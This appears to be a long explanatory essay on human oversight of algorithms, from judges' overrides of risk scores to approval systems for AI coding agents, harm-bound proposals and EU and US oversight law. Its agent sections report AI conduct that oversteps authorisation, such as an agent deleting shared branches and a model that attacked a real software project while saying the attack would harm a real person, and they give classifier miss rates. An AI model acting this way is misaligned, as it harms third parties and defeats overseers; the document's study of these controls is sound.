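The case for limiting discretion is strongest in the mid-Atlantic city. Its judges' release rates ranged from about 70% to over 95%, so whether a defendant was released depended partly on which judge was on duty. Most overrides also made predictions worse. Child protection decisions are similarly inconsistent. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) found that senior hotline workers were far more likely than junior ones to order an investigation, even for cases with the same score and similar characteristics.

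The case for discretion is that a rule based on the score cannot account for facts that the software lacks or has wrong. In Colorado, the law requires workers to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has a low score because it has no history. A rule that forced teams to investigate every child with the highest score would also have added little. When teams could not see the score, the highest-scoring children they chose not to investigate later suffered much more harm than average (0.6 standard deviations). When teams could see it, the difference was only 0.1, so they had already found most of the children the rule was meant to protect.

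Giving discretion only to the people who use it well would be a compromise, but one that is hard to apply because those people are hard to identify. The average judge in the city released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate of 16%, chance alone could move one judge's rate by three percentage points either way, which is more than the average difference between judges and the algorithm.

Limiting one kind of override is more practical. The city could let judges release anyone, but require a second judge's approval to jail someone whom the software would release. Wrongly jailing someone takes away their liberty, and the mistake never shows up in the records. Child-protection teams should keep more freedom to override, if they can see the original records and the agency checks what happens to the children they don't visit.

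### A monitoring procedure

A court or agency can start with a small routine and expand it if it finds problems.

1. **Audit a random sample.** Each month, draw perhaps 50 cases, including ones in which the person followed the recommendation. Have two experienced colleagues decide each case from the file without seeing the original decision, the recommendation or the outcome. Auditing only the overrides would miss people who followed a faulty score. For families whom nobody visited, look for outcomes in records from outside the agency, such as hospital admissions.

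2. **Compare similar cases.** Compare cases with and without overrides within narrow bands of risk, and keep overrides towards release separate from overrides towards jail. Use random assignment of cases if the court has it. Otherwise, hide the recommendation in a random share of cases near the threshold, if the law allows. Report extreme scores separately too. In transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that workers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle.

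3. **Watch for drift.** Suppose judges see 200 recommendations to release each month and usually override 12% of them, or 24. Chance alone would keep most months between about 15 and 33, so 40 overrides call for an explanation. It may be a software update, a broken input, a new group of staff or an approaching election. Check calibration at the same time, because people may be overriding more often for the good reason that the scores have become worse.

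4. **Decide in advance what would change the division of authority.** The people accountable for the losses should write these rules before they see the results. For example:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The software used wrong inputs | Hide the affected scores until someone fixes them, and review past decisions |
| Overrides are outside the usual range for two months | Audit more cases, but leave authority as it is |
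| Over a year, overrides towards jail prevent too little misconduct to justify them | Require a second judge's approval |
| Overrides for one stated reason improve decisions | Add that fact to the software, or leave such cases to people |
| People do no better with the recommendation than without it | Change how the software presents it, or withdraw it |

Without such rules, a single notorious case may determine policy. If a defendant kills someone after a judge releases him against the software's advice, people will push to ban all such releases, although one case is very little evidence about the hundreds of others.

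## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent can propose hundreds of actions in a single task, each of which may build on earlier ones, whereas a judge who overrides a risk score decides one case. Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an agent to move the customer records to a new database. The agent reads files, writes code, runs commands and copies data, and may take 1,000 actions before it finishes. If the programmer spent 20 seconds approving each action, the approvals would take more than five hours.

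### How small risks add up

If each action has an independent probability p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Risk of each action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Under a rule that blocks every action with a risk above 0.1%, a 1,000-action task can still do harm more often than not. To keep the risk of the whole task at 5%, each action's risk would have to stay below about 0.005%.

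The 63% figure assumes that the risks of the actions are independent. If the agent instead misunderstands the request in one task out of 1,000, and does harm with every action in that task but in no others, each action still has a 0.1% risk, but the risk for the whole task is also only 0.1%. When nobody knows how the risks are related, adding them up is safe because the chance of at least one harm cannot exceed the sum.

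A limit on each action also misses harm that comes from a combination of actions. Copying customer records into a shared folder may be harmless, and so may publishing that folder a few hours later. Doing both leaks the records, so whoever checks the second action needs to know about the first.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes a gate that divides a limit for the whole task among its steps. A judge model scores how dangerous each proposed action looks, and the gate blocks those that reach a cut-off. To set the cut-off, the developer collects n actions known to be dangerous and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. If a task has up to H actions and the chance of letting a dangerous one through must stay below δ, the cut-off is the score in position

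(n + 1) × δ / H, rounded down

With a 5% limit, the developer needs 999 examples to put the cut-off at the lowest score for 50 actions, and 19,999 examples for 1,000 actions. With fewer examples, the cut-off's position rounds down to zero and the gate blocks every action. The guarantee also requires that the dangerous actions in use resemble the examples, so it does not hold against someone trying to fool the judge.

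### Permission systems in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offers the three usual checks. A person can approve each action, fixed rules can allow or forbid some actions in advance, or a second model can judge each action and block the risky ones. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six settings that combine these checks.

| Mode | What runs without asking | Suggested use |
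|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working folders, and some other minor actions | Sensitive work or unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands | Code that the user is reviewing |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that the second model approves | Exploring code before changing it |
| Auto | Everything, subject to background checks | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Reading and pre-approved tools, with everything else refused | Locked-down scripts |
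| Bypass permissions | Everything | Isolated machines only |

A rule that forbids an action applies whichever mode the programmer chooses, so the shop could forbid the agent from touching its payment system.

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on several of its plans in August. By December, new versions of Claude Code started in auto mode in most interactive sessions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design:

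1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the second model, called the classifier. A fast first stage gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about it more carefully and decides.
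4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve a bad action. It checks whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

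*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, tests a similar guardrail. The guardrail labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and sends the agent brief feedback when it blocks one. The separate label for unrelated actions is useful because an agent that strays from its task may do harm that no list of dangerous commands covers.

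Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless actions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Like setting the cut-offs in the emergency department, accepting this trade-off means weighing the losses from each kind of error, and Anthropic has made that choice for most of its users.

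The 17% is the most relevant figure, because it comes from real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. It is uncertain because the sample was only 52 actions, of which about nine got through, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Somebody had also noticed all 52 actions, and the classifier may do worse on those that go unnoticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on an outside stress test that also found a high miss rate when the user's permission was ambiguous.

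### What approval rates can show

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97% by August and takes this as a sign that many users click through prompts without reading them.

Programmers may well approve an agent's actions without reading the prompts, but an approval rate, like a judge's override rate, cannot prove it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous. A programmer who reads every prompt and rejects exactly those 30 approves 97% of the actions. So does a programmer who rejects 30 at random and catches only about one of the dangerous ones.

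Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. This suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to single commands, which are more numerous and harder to understand. But users can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one.

There is better evidence that people tire of approval prompts. Anthropic reports that users started a quarter of interactive sessions with all prompts turned off. Without a classifier, nothing would check the agent's actions for those users.

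### People and the classifier on dangerous commands

A direct test of attention is to plant a dangerous action and see who catches it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, whom it paid through a research company. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no damage.) The testers knew that they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands. Its published totals imply these results:

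| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

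Catch rates also fell during long sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the likely cause, although long sessions may have differed from short ones in other ways.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and it benefits if customers let agents work longer without interruption. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. A programmer who sees a command that would delete the company's customer records has a stronger reason to read it, and may know that the records have no backup. The study therefore probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own systems. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the classifier could well still do better on obvious dangers even if programmers were several times as careful as the testers.

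Neither a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions nor a classifier that catches 89% makes a long task safe. If each of an agent's 1,000 proposed actions has an independent 0.1% chance of being dangerous, the reviewer reduces the chance of harm from 63% to 58%, and the classifier reduces it to 10%. Even 10% is too high when a shop's only copy of its customer records is at stake.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions.

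For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. Its engineers wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully.

### Why the agent's own judgement is not enough

Asking the agent whether its next action is harmful would be a simpler check, but an investigation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gives a reason not to rely on it. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during one of the institute's security tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and added more and more evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the test.

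Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the attack would harm a real person when the researchers asked it directly, but it attacked as often as before when they let it continue the task with the same information. Six of the seven models in this experiment often showed this gap between their answers and their actions. The size of the gap depended on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the target was real. Even so, a model that can recognise a harmful action may still take it, so a separate check has to be able to stop the action.

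### Rejecting an action on a cautious hypothesis

A separate check that relies on a single best estimate of how the world works may also overlook a less likely theory under which the action would be a disaster. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule to address this. The system keeps many theories and updates the probability of each as data arrive. It rejects an action if any plausible theory puts the probability of harm above a fixed limit.

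Suppose the shop's agent proposes to delete what looks like an old copy of the customer records.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm from deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the copy | 90% | 0.1% |
| Another team uses it | 9% | 60% |
| It is the only complete backup | 1% | 100% |

The average chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 60% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 6.5%. With a limit of 10%, a rule based on the average would allow the deletion. The cautious rule would reject it if the second theory counts as plausible, because that theory puts the chance of harm at 60%.

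A theory is plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories. The choice of α decides the case:

| α | Plausible theories | Highest chance of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | The first | 0.1% | Allow |
| 5% | The first two | 60% | Reject |
| 0.5% | All three | 100% | Reject |

Bengio and colleagues prove that this rule bounds the true chance of harm under certain assumptions. The set of theories must be countable, meaning that someone could number them one by one. One of them must be true, and the system must have given it some probability P before seeing any data. If α is smaller than δ × P, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance given by a plausible theory, whatever the action or step.

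The proof shows that the true theory is unlikely to drop out of the plausible set. Misleading evidence can lower the theory's probability for a time, but the chance that this probability ever falls below δ × P is at most δ. While it stays above that level, the theory counts as plausible, so the highest chance of harm given by any plausible theory is at least as high as the true chance. The proof does not require the data to come from a fixed source, which is important because an agent's own actions change what it sees next.

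The paper also proves a simpler result for independent data from an unchanging source. Once the system has enough data, it needs only the theory with the largest product of its probability and the chance of harm it predicts. In this example, that is the theory that another team uses the copy. The result does not specify how much data is enough, and an agent at work rarely gets data of this kind.

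### Objections to the harm bound

The guarantee can require extreme caution. If the true theory started with a probability of 1% and the shop wants the bound to hold with 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. Any theory with a probability above about 1 in 2,000 could then block an action. For almost any action an agent takes, someone could probably construct a theory of that probability in which the action ends badly.

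Bengio and colleagues found this problem in their own experiment. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown rewards, and an "explosion" ended the game if a reward exceeded a certain level. With a very small α, the rule rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as a rule that used the average chance of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule in practice, though a small game is weak evidence about larger systems.

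The experiment also shows why a limit on each action is not enough. One version of the guardrail used the true chance of an explosion. With a limit of 10% per action, it still had a high death rate, because 25 actions at 10% each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

A real system probably could not meet the assumptions, either. A complete theory of a company's computers and staff is too large to write down, let alone compare with millions of others before each action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the calculation, but the proof does not cover approximation errors. Someone must also define harm and record when it happens. As long as the records are right, no data can distinguish a theory that predicts harm from one that predicts only recorded harm.

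A further difficulty is getting a trained model to report what it has learned about harm. In an online discussion of *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a participant sympathetic to the project agreed that the project would have to solve this problem, and described its ambition as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

The rule also ignores the harm from doing nothing. If the shop's old database is failing, the shop could lose its records by refusing to move them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) deals with this by measuring how much the system raises the risk of harm compared with never acting. It measures the rise in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. If the records have a 1% chance of being lost without the agent, a rise of 0.69 would double the odds and bring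 the chance to about 2%.

That paper sets one threshold for each output and another for the system's whole course of action, so it also addresses accumulated risk. Its theorems give an upper bound on the probability that training produces a predictor that breaks the second threshold. The work is part of a plan by LawZero, an organisation that Bengio co-leads, to build an AI trained only to estimate probabilities and not to pursue goals. People would still have to choose both thresholds and decide what counts as harm.

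### Where to put the human checks

Much current advice to companies is to require human approval according to how risky, sensitive and hard to reverse an action is, and to relax the requirement as an agent proves reliable. Singapore's government, for example, recommends checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that people can oversee agents as agents are now designed. The user has to pursue a goal, follow a fast stream of technical detail and judge each request for approval, all at once. They also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who delegate the work gradually lose the skill they need to check it.

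They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make careful review even less likely.

This is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. Decades of research on automation have documented the loss of attention and skill, but some of the evidence on AI comes from programmers' accounts of their own boredom and from studies of chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk, not an observation. The farming trial supports the general worry, since experts adopted an agent's choices without noticing, but it did not test whether oversight gets worse over months of use.

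The two positions are closer than they seem. Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve people's attention for the decisions that need it, group related actions for review, and require explicit approval before consequential steps. But their argument shows two weaknesses in the usual advice.

Showing people fewer prompts will not be enough to make their approvals reliable. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. A person who approves one important action a day still needs to see what it will change, whether anyone can undo it and what the alternatives are. They also need enough practice at the work to notice when something is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without the agent, and that whoever approves an action should not stand to gain from it.

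The idea that an agent can earn more freedom through a good record is also weak. After 3,000 irreversible actions without harm, a company can be 95% confident that the risk of each is below 0.1%. But at 0.1% per action, the chance of harm over 1,000 actions is 63%. A new version of the model may also behave differently, so the record would have to start again. A good record is therefore a better reason to relax checks on actions that people can undo than on those they cannot.

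For the database move, the shop might divide the checks like this:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Edit code in the project | Yes | The programmer reviews the changes together afterwards |
| Run commands on a test copy of the data | Yes | The classifier |
| Switch the live shop to the new database | With some disruption | A person approves after seeing the test results and the way back |
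| Delete the old database | No | A second person approves after restoring a backup as a test |
| Send customer records outside the company | No | A fixed rule forbids it |

Only two of these actions interrupt a person. The programmer should also read the plan before the work starts, but approving the plan does not justify approving every later step, because the agent may depart from the plan.

The shop also needs limits on the task as a whole. To limit the damage, it can have the agent work on a copy of the records, with a password that doesn't allow it to delete the original, and cap the number of records it may change before someone checks the changes. This is more practical than adding up the estimated risk of each action and stopping the agent when the total reaches 1%, which would require reliable estimates of risks as small as 1 in 100,000. The language models tested earlier were off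 by several percentage points on much easier questions.

The shop can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally planting a known error in the agent's work, with a safeguard so that approving it does nothing, a method Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Twenty planted errors would give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate, since someone who catches 80% on average could easily catch 13 or 19. But they would be enough to identify a reviewer who catches 14%, the share that Anthropic's testers caught. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also a form of workplace surveillance, and suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. If managers used the results to punish people, reviewers would have a reason to reject harmless actions to be safe.

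## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties of oversight

If a reviewer approves a command that deletes a shop's customer records, the shop may blame her because she had the power to reject it, even if she had little real influence over what the agent did. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes role responsibility, the duties that come with a person's job, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. Someone with a lot of role responsibility but little causal responsibility can become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a machine's failure as the front of a car takes the impact in a crash.

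### Measuring the person's share of a decision

Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility by how unpredictable the person's action remains to someone who already knows the machine's output:

person's share = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

X is the person's action and Y is the machine's recommendation. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the result is certain and 1 for a fair coin toss. H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about X and Y together, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known.

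Suppose the chest-pain machine recommends discharge for half the patients and observation for the other half, and the physician overrides the two recommendations equally often.

| How often she overrides the machine | Her share of the decisions |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 case in 50 | 14% |
| 1 case in 10 | 47% |
| 1 case in 2 | 100% |

In the last row, her decisions have no connection with the machine's recommendations.

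The measure shows how much a physician affects decisions, not whether she improves them. A physician who overrides one case in ten at random has the same 47% share as one who corrects real mistakes. If her only override in 1,000 cases saves a patient with a torn aorta, her share is 1%. If she examines every patient carefully and always reaches the machine's answer independently, her share is zero. A low share is therefore a reason to look more closely at her role, but it does not prove that she was careless.

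### Why the final say may change little

Suppose half of a group of patients are ill, the physician alone is right about 70% of them, and the machine is right about 95%. Their errors are independent, and both kinds of error are equally bad. If the machine classifies a patient as ill and the physician thinks he is well, the probability that he is ill is

(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) = 89%

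She should follow the machine, both in this case and when their opinions are reversed. She has the final say on every patient but no good reason to overrule the machine. If the machine were right only 65% of the time, the probability would be 44%, and she should follow her own opinion.

In practice, some of her evidence will be stronger than the rest, so she should sometimes overrule even a better machine. Douer and Meyer model this using sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence for one kind of case and the average for the other. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, her share of the responsibility falls below 20%, and above three times it is close to zero.

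A person's share of responsibility can be larger if she and the machine's designers weigh errors differently. In one example, the machine is three times as sensitive as the person, but her share rises to between 40% and 50% when their decision criteria differ by more than a factor of ten. She then overrides the machine because she disagrees with how it weighs errors, not because she knows more about the case.

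*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested these predictions on 60 students who acted as factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green signal showed a machine's classification. The researchers controlled how informative the lengths and signals were.

| Student's own information | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
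|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap is in the second row. The strong machine alone classified 87% of items correctly, but the students with weak information who used it performed about as well as a machine that is right 84% of the time. These students influenced the decisions too much and made them worse. An employer who simply urges reviewers to override the machine more often could have the same effect.

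### Judging one decision after a bad outcome

A person's average share of responsibility does not show whether they acted badly in a particular case. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) begins with the Swiss bank UBS, which reported losses of over $2 billion in 2011 from one trader's unauthorised deals. The bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its internal systems, and its chief executive resigned. But such systems give many false alarms, so ignoring a warning is not always a mistake.

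They propose judging an action by what the person knew at the time. When losses are the only concern, their measure becomes

reasonableness = e^−(risk of the chosen action − lowest available risk)

Discharging the 58-year-old woman carries a risk of 5.0, compared with 2.9 for observation, and scores 12%. Discharging the 45-year-old man carries a risk of 2.50, compared with 2.45 for observation, and scores 95%, which would not change even if he had a heart attack that night.

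However, the percentages depend on the units of loss. Halving every loss in the department's table would leave every threshold unchanged but raise the woman's score from 12% to 35%. The measure can rank decisions made under the same loss table, but it can't establish what score counts as negligence.

### When a score counts as a decision

The difference between formal authority and influence also matters in European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only when a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to get human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

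The rules are stricter for health data. A hospital that let its machine decide by itself to discharge patients would probably need the patients' explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, along with safeguards.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" after the machine has in effect decided. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, addressed a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to let her see her data and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weights secret, and said that the lenders made the decisions.

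The lender could not explain the score to the loan applicant because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under these rules, SCHUFA would not have to explain it to her if the lender alone had made a decision.

The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court as saying that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the court left the German court to decide whether the score had played a determining role in this refusal and whether an exception applied.

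The judgment gives no percentage at which a lender "draws strongly" on a score. Agreement between the lender's decisions and the score is useful evidence, but it has the same weakness as Douer and Meyer's measure: a loan officer might reach the same answers independently. A bank could test this by having its officers decide a random sample of applications before they see the score and again afterwards. If they change their decisions whenever the score disagrees, the bank will find it hard to argue that the score is only advice.

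### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

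- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any case
- stop the system safely

For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, notes that an organisation using a high-risk system must also ensure that its overseers have competence, training, authority and support.

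The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 requires overseers to be able to stay aware of automation bias, but being aware of it is different from resisting it. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions might have known about the bias and still made the same mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many patients a physician must see in an hour.

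An organisation's compliance is also hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for judging whether oversight is effective or whether an overseer understands a system well enough. It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a stop button exists than to confirm that a tired physician would press it in time.

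### US guidance on clinical software

In the United States, the main question is whether software that supports clinical decisions is a medical device. If it is, the maker may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding, explains the four conditions that software must meet to avoid being a device:

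1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of an electrocardiogram.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

FDA's previous guidance (2022) said that any risk score for a specific disease broke the third condition. FDA has removed that statement, as the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. FDA still holds that software giving one specific output breaks the condition, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples of such software include several risk scores.

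| What the software predicts | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Future heart events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| The same, but within the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |
| Death or complications within 90 days and one year of a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | Regulates it as a device |

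In FDA's public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explained that the 24-hour score does not meet the fourth condition. FDA argues that people in a hurry rely more on the machine because they have too little time to consider other information. The pathology experts also gave the machine more weight when hurried.

Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA has not made clear how far ahead a score must predict to escape regulation. They see the changes as a push towards deregulation, but the law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the changes are not a fundamental shift.

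The chest-pain machine would still be a device because it reads the electrocardiogram itself. If a physician read the trace and typed in her findings, the machine might meet the first condition. But the decision to send home someone with chest pain is probably too urgent to meet the fourth, even though the forecast covers 30 days.

The FDA accepts a prioritised list of options under the third condition, so showing the risks of all three actions is legally safer than showing only "observe". A single recommendation would be especially hard to defend for the 45-year-old man, because discharge and observation are both clinically reasonable.

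### Green's criticism of human oversight

All these rules give an important role to a person who can review or reject the machine's output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and made two objections. First, the policies assume people can do things the evidence suggests they cannot, such as spot a machine's errors and correct its biases. Second, the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can buy a bad algorithm, put an employee in charge of the final decision, and blame the employee when the algorithm causes harm.

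The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the first objection with about 1,400 professionals in hiring and banking in Italy and Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports that the professionals followed recommendations from a discriminatory system as often as those from a system designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. People who decided without AI also discriminated, while those who used the fair system made less gender-biased choices. Fixing the system therefore helped more than relying on people to correct it.

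One reason may be that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. Suppose a machine recommends 60 of 100 qualified men for interviews but only 45 of 100 equally qualified women. A recruiter can find a plausible reason for each rejection, and only someone who compares the totals will see the pattern. Motives also mattered, as participants in the Commission's experiment said in interviews that they put their company's interests before fairness.

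Green's first objection is too broad if it means that people can never oversee a machine. Child-protection workers, for example, caught faulty scores when they could check the original records. The objection is much stronger when the overseer has only the same information as the machine. The experiment didn't cover how organisations choose systems or assign blame, so it did not test the second objection.

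### Institutional checks, training and the power to stop

Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the system. This would put the burden of proof on the agency rather than on the employee who receives the recommendations. The process would take time, and the approval could go out of date when the software changed, so the agency would need to repeat the tests.

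Training overseers can help when feedback is clear and prompt, but it is less likely to help with rare failures that they may never see. The power to stop the machine helps even if nobody understands the fault, as long as someone notices the harm. But the hospital also needs a way to work without the machine, because the physician on duty may hesitate too long if switching it off on a busy night would leave 30 patients waiting.

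In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight also depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. For instance, a risk score that looks precise may discourage a professional from asking a colleague for advice. The SCHUFA case illustrates the value of hearing from the people affected, because it was the loan applicant who challenged the data. The argument is plausible, but Banks does not test whether better relationships reduce harm.

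### What an overseer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, combine many of these ideas in a framework. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so appointing an overseer is not enough. They divide oversight into three layers. In the emergency department, the physician would correct individual orders, a second team would look for patterns across patients and have the machine repaired, and a compliance officer would enforce the legal rules.

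Their conditions for successful monitoring and intervention can be grouped into five needs:

| Need | In the emergency department | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The physician sees the inputs, the probability and the risk of each action | She can't tell that a blood result is missing |
| Competence | She can assess chest pain without the machine and knows where it tends to fail | Her unaided decisions get worse over the years |
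| Time | Reviewing 40 orders at five minutes each takes more than three hours of her shift | She approves most orders within seconds |
| Authority | She can cancel an order, and someone on every shift can stop the machine | She needs a manager's permission to override |
| A route to report faults | Her report reaches people who can check other patients and repair the machine | Physicians quietly work around the same fault for months |

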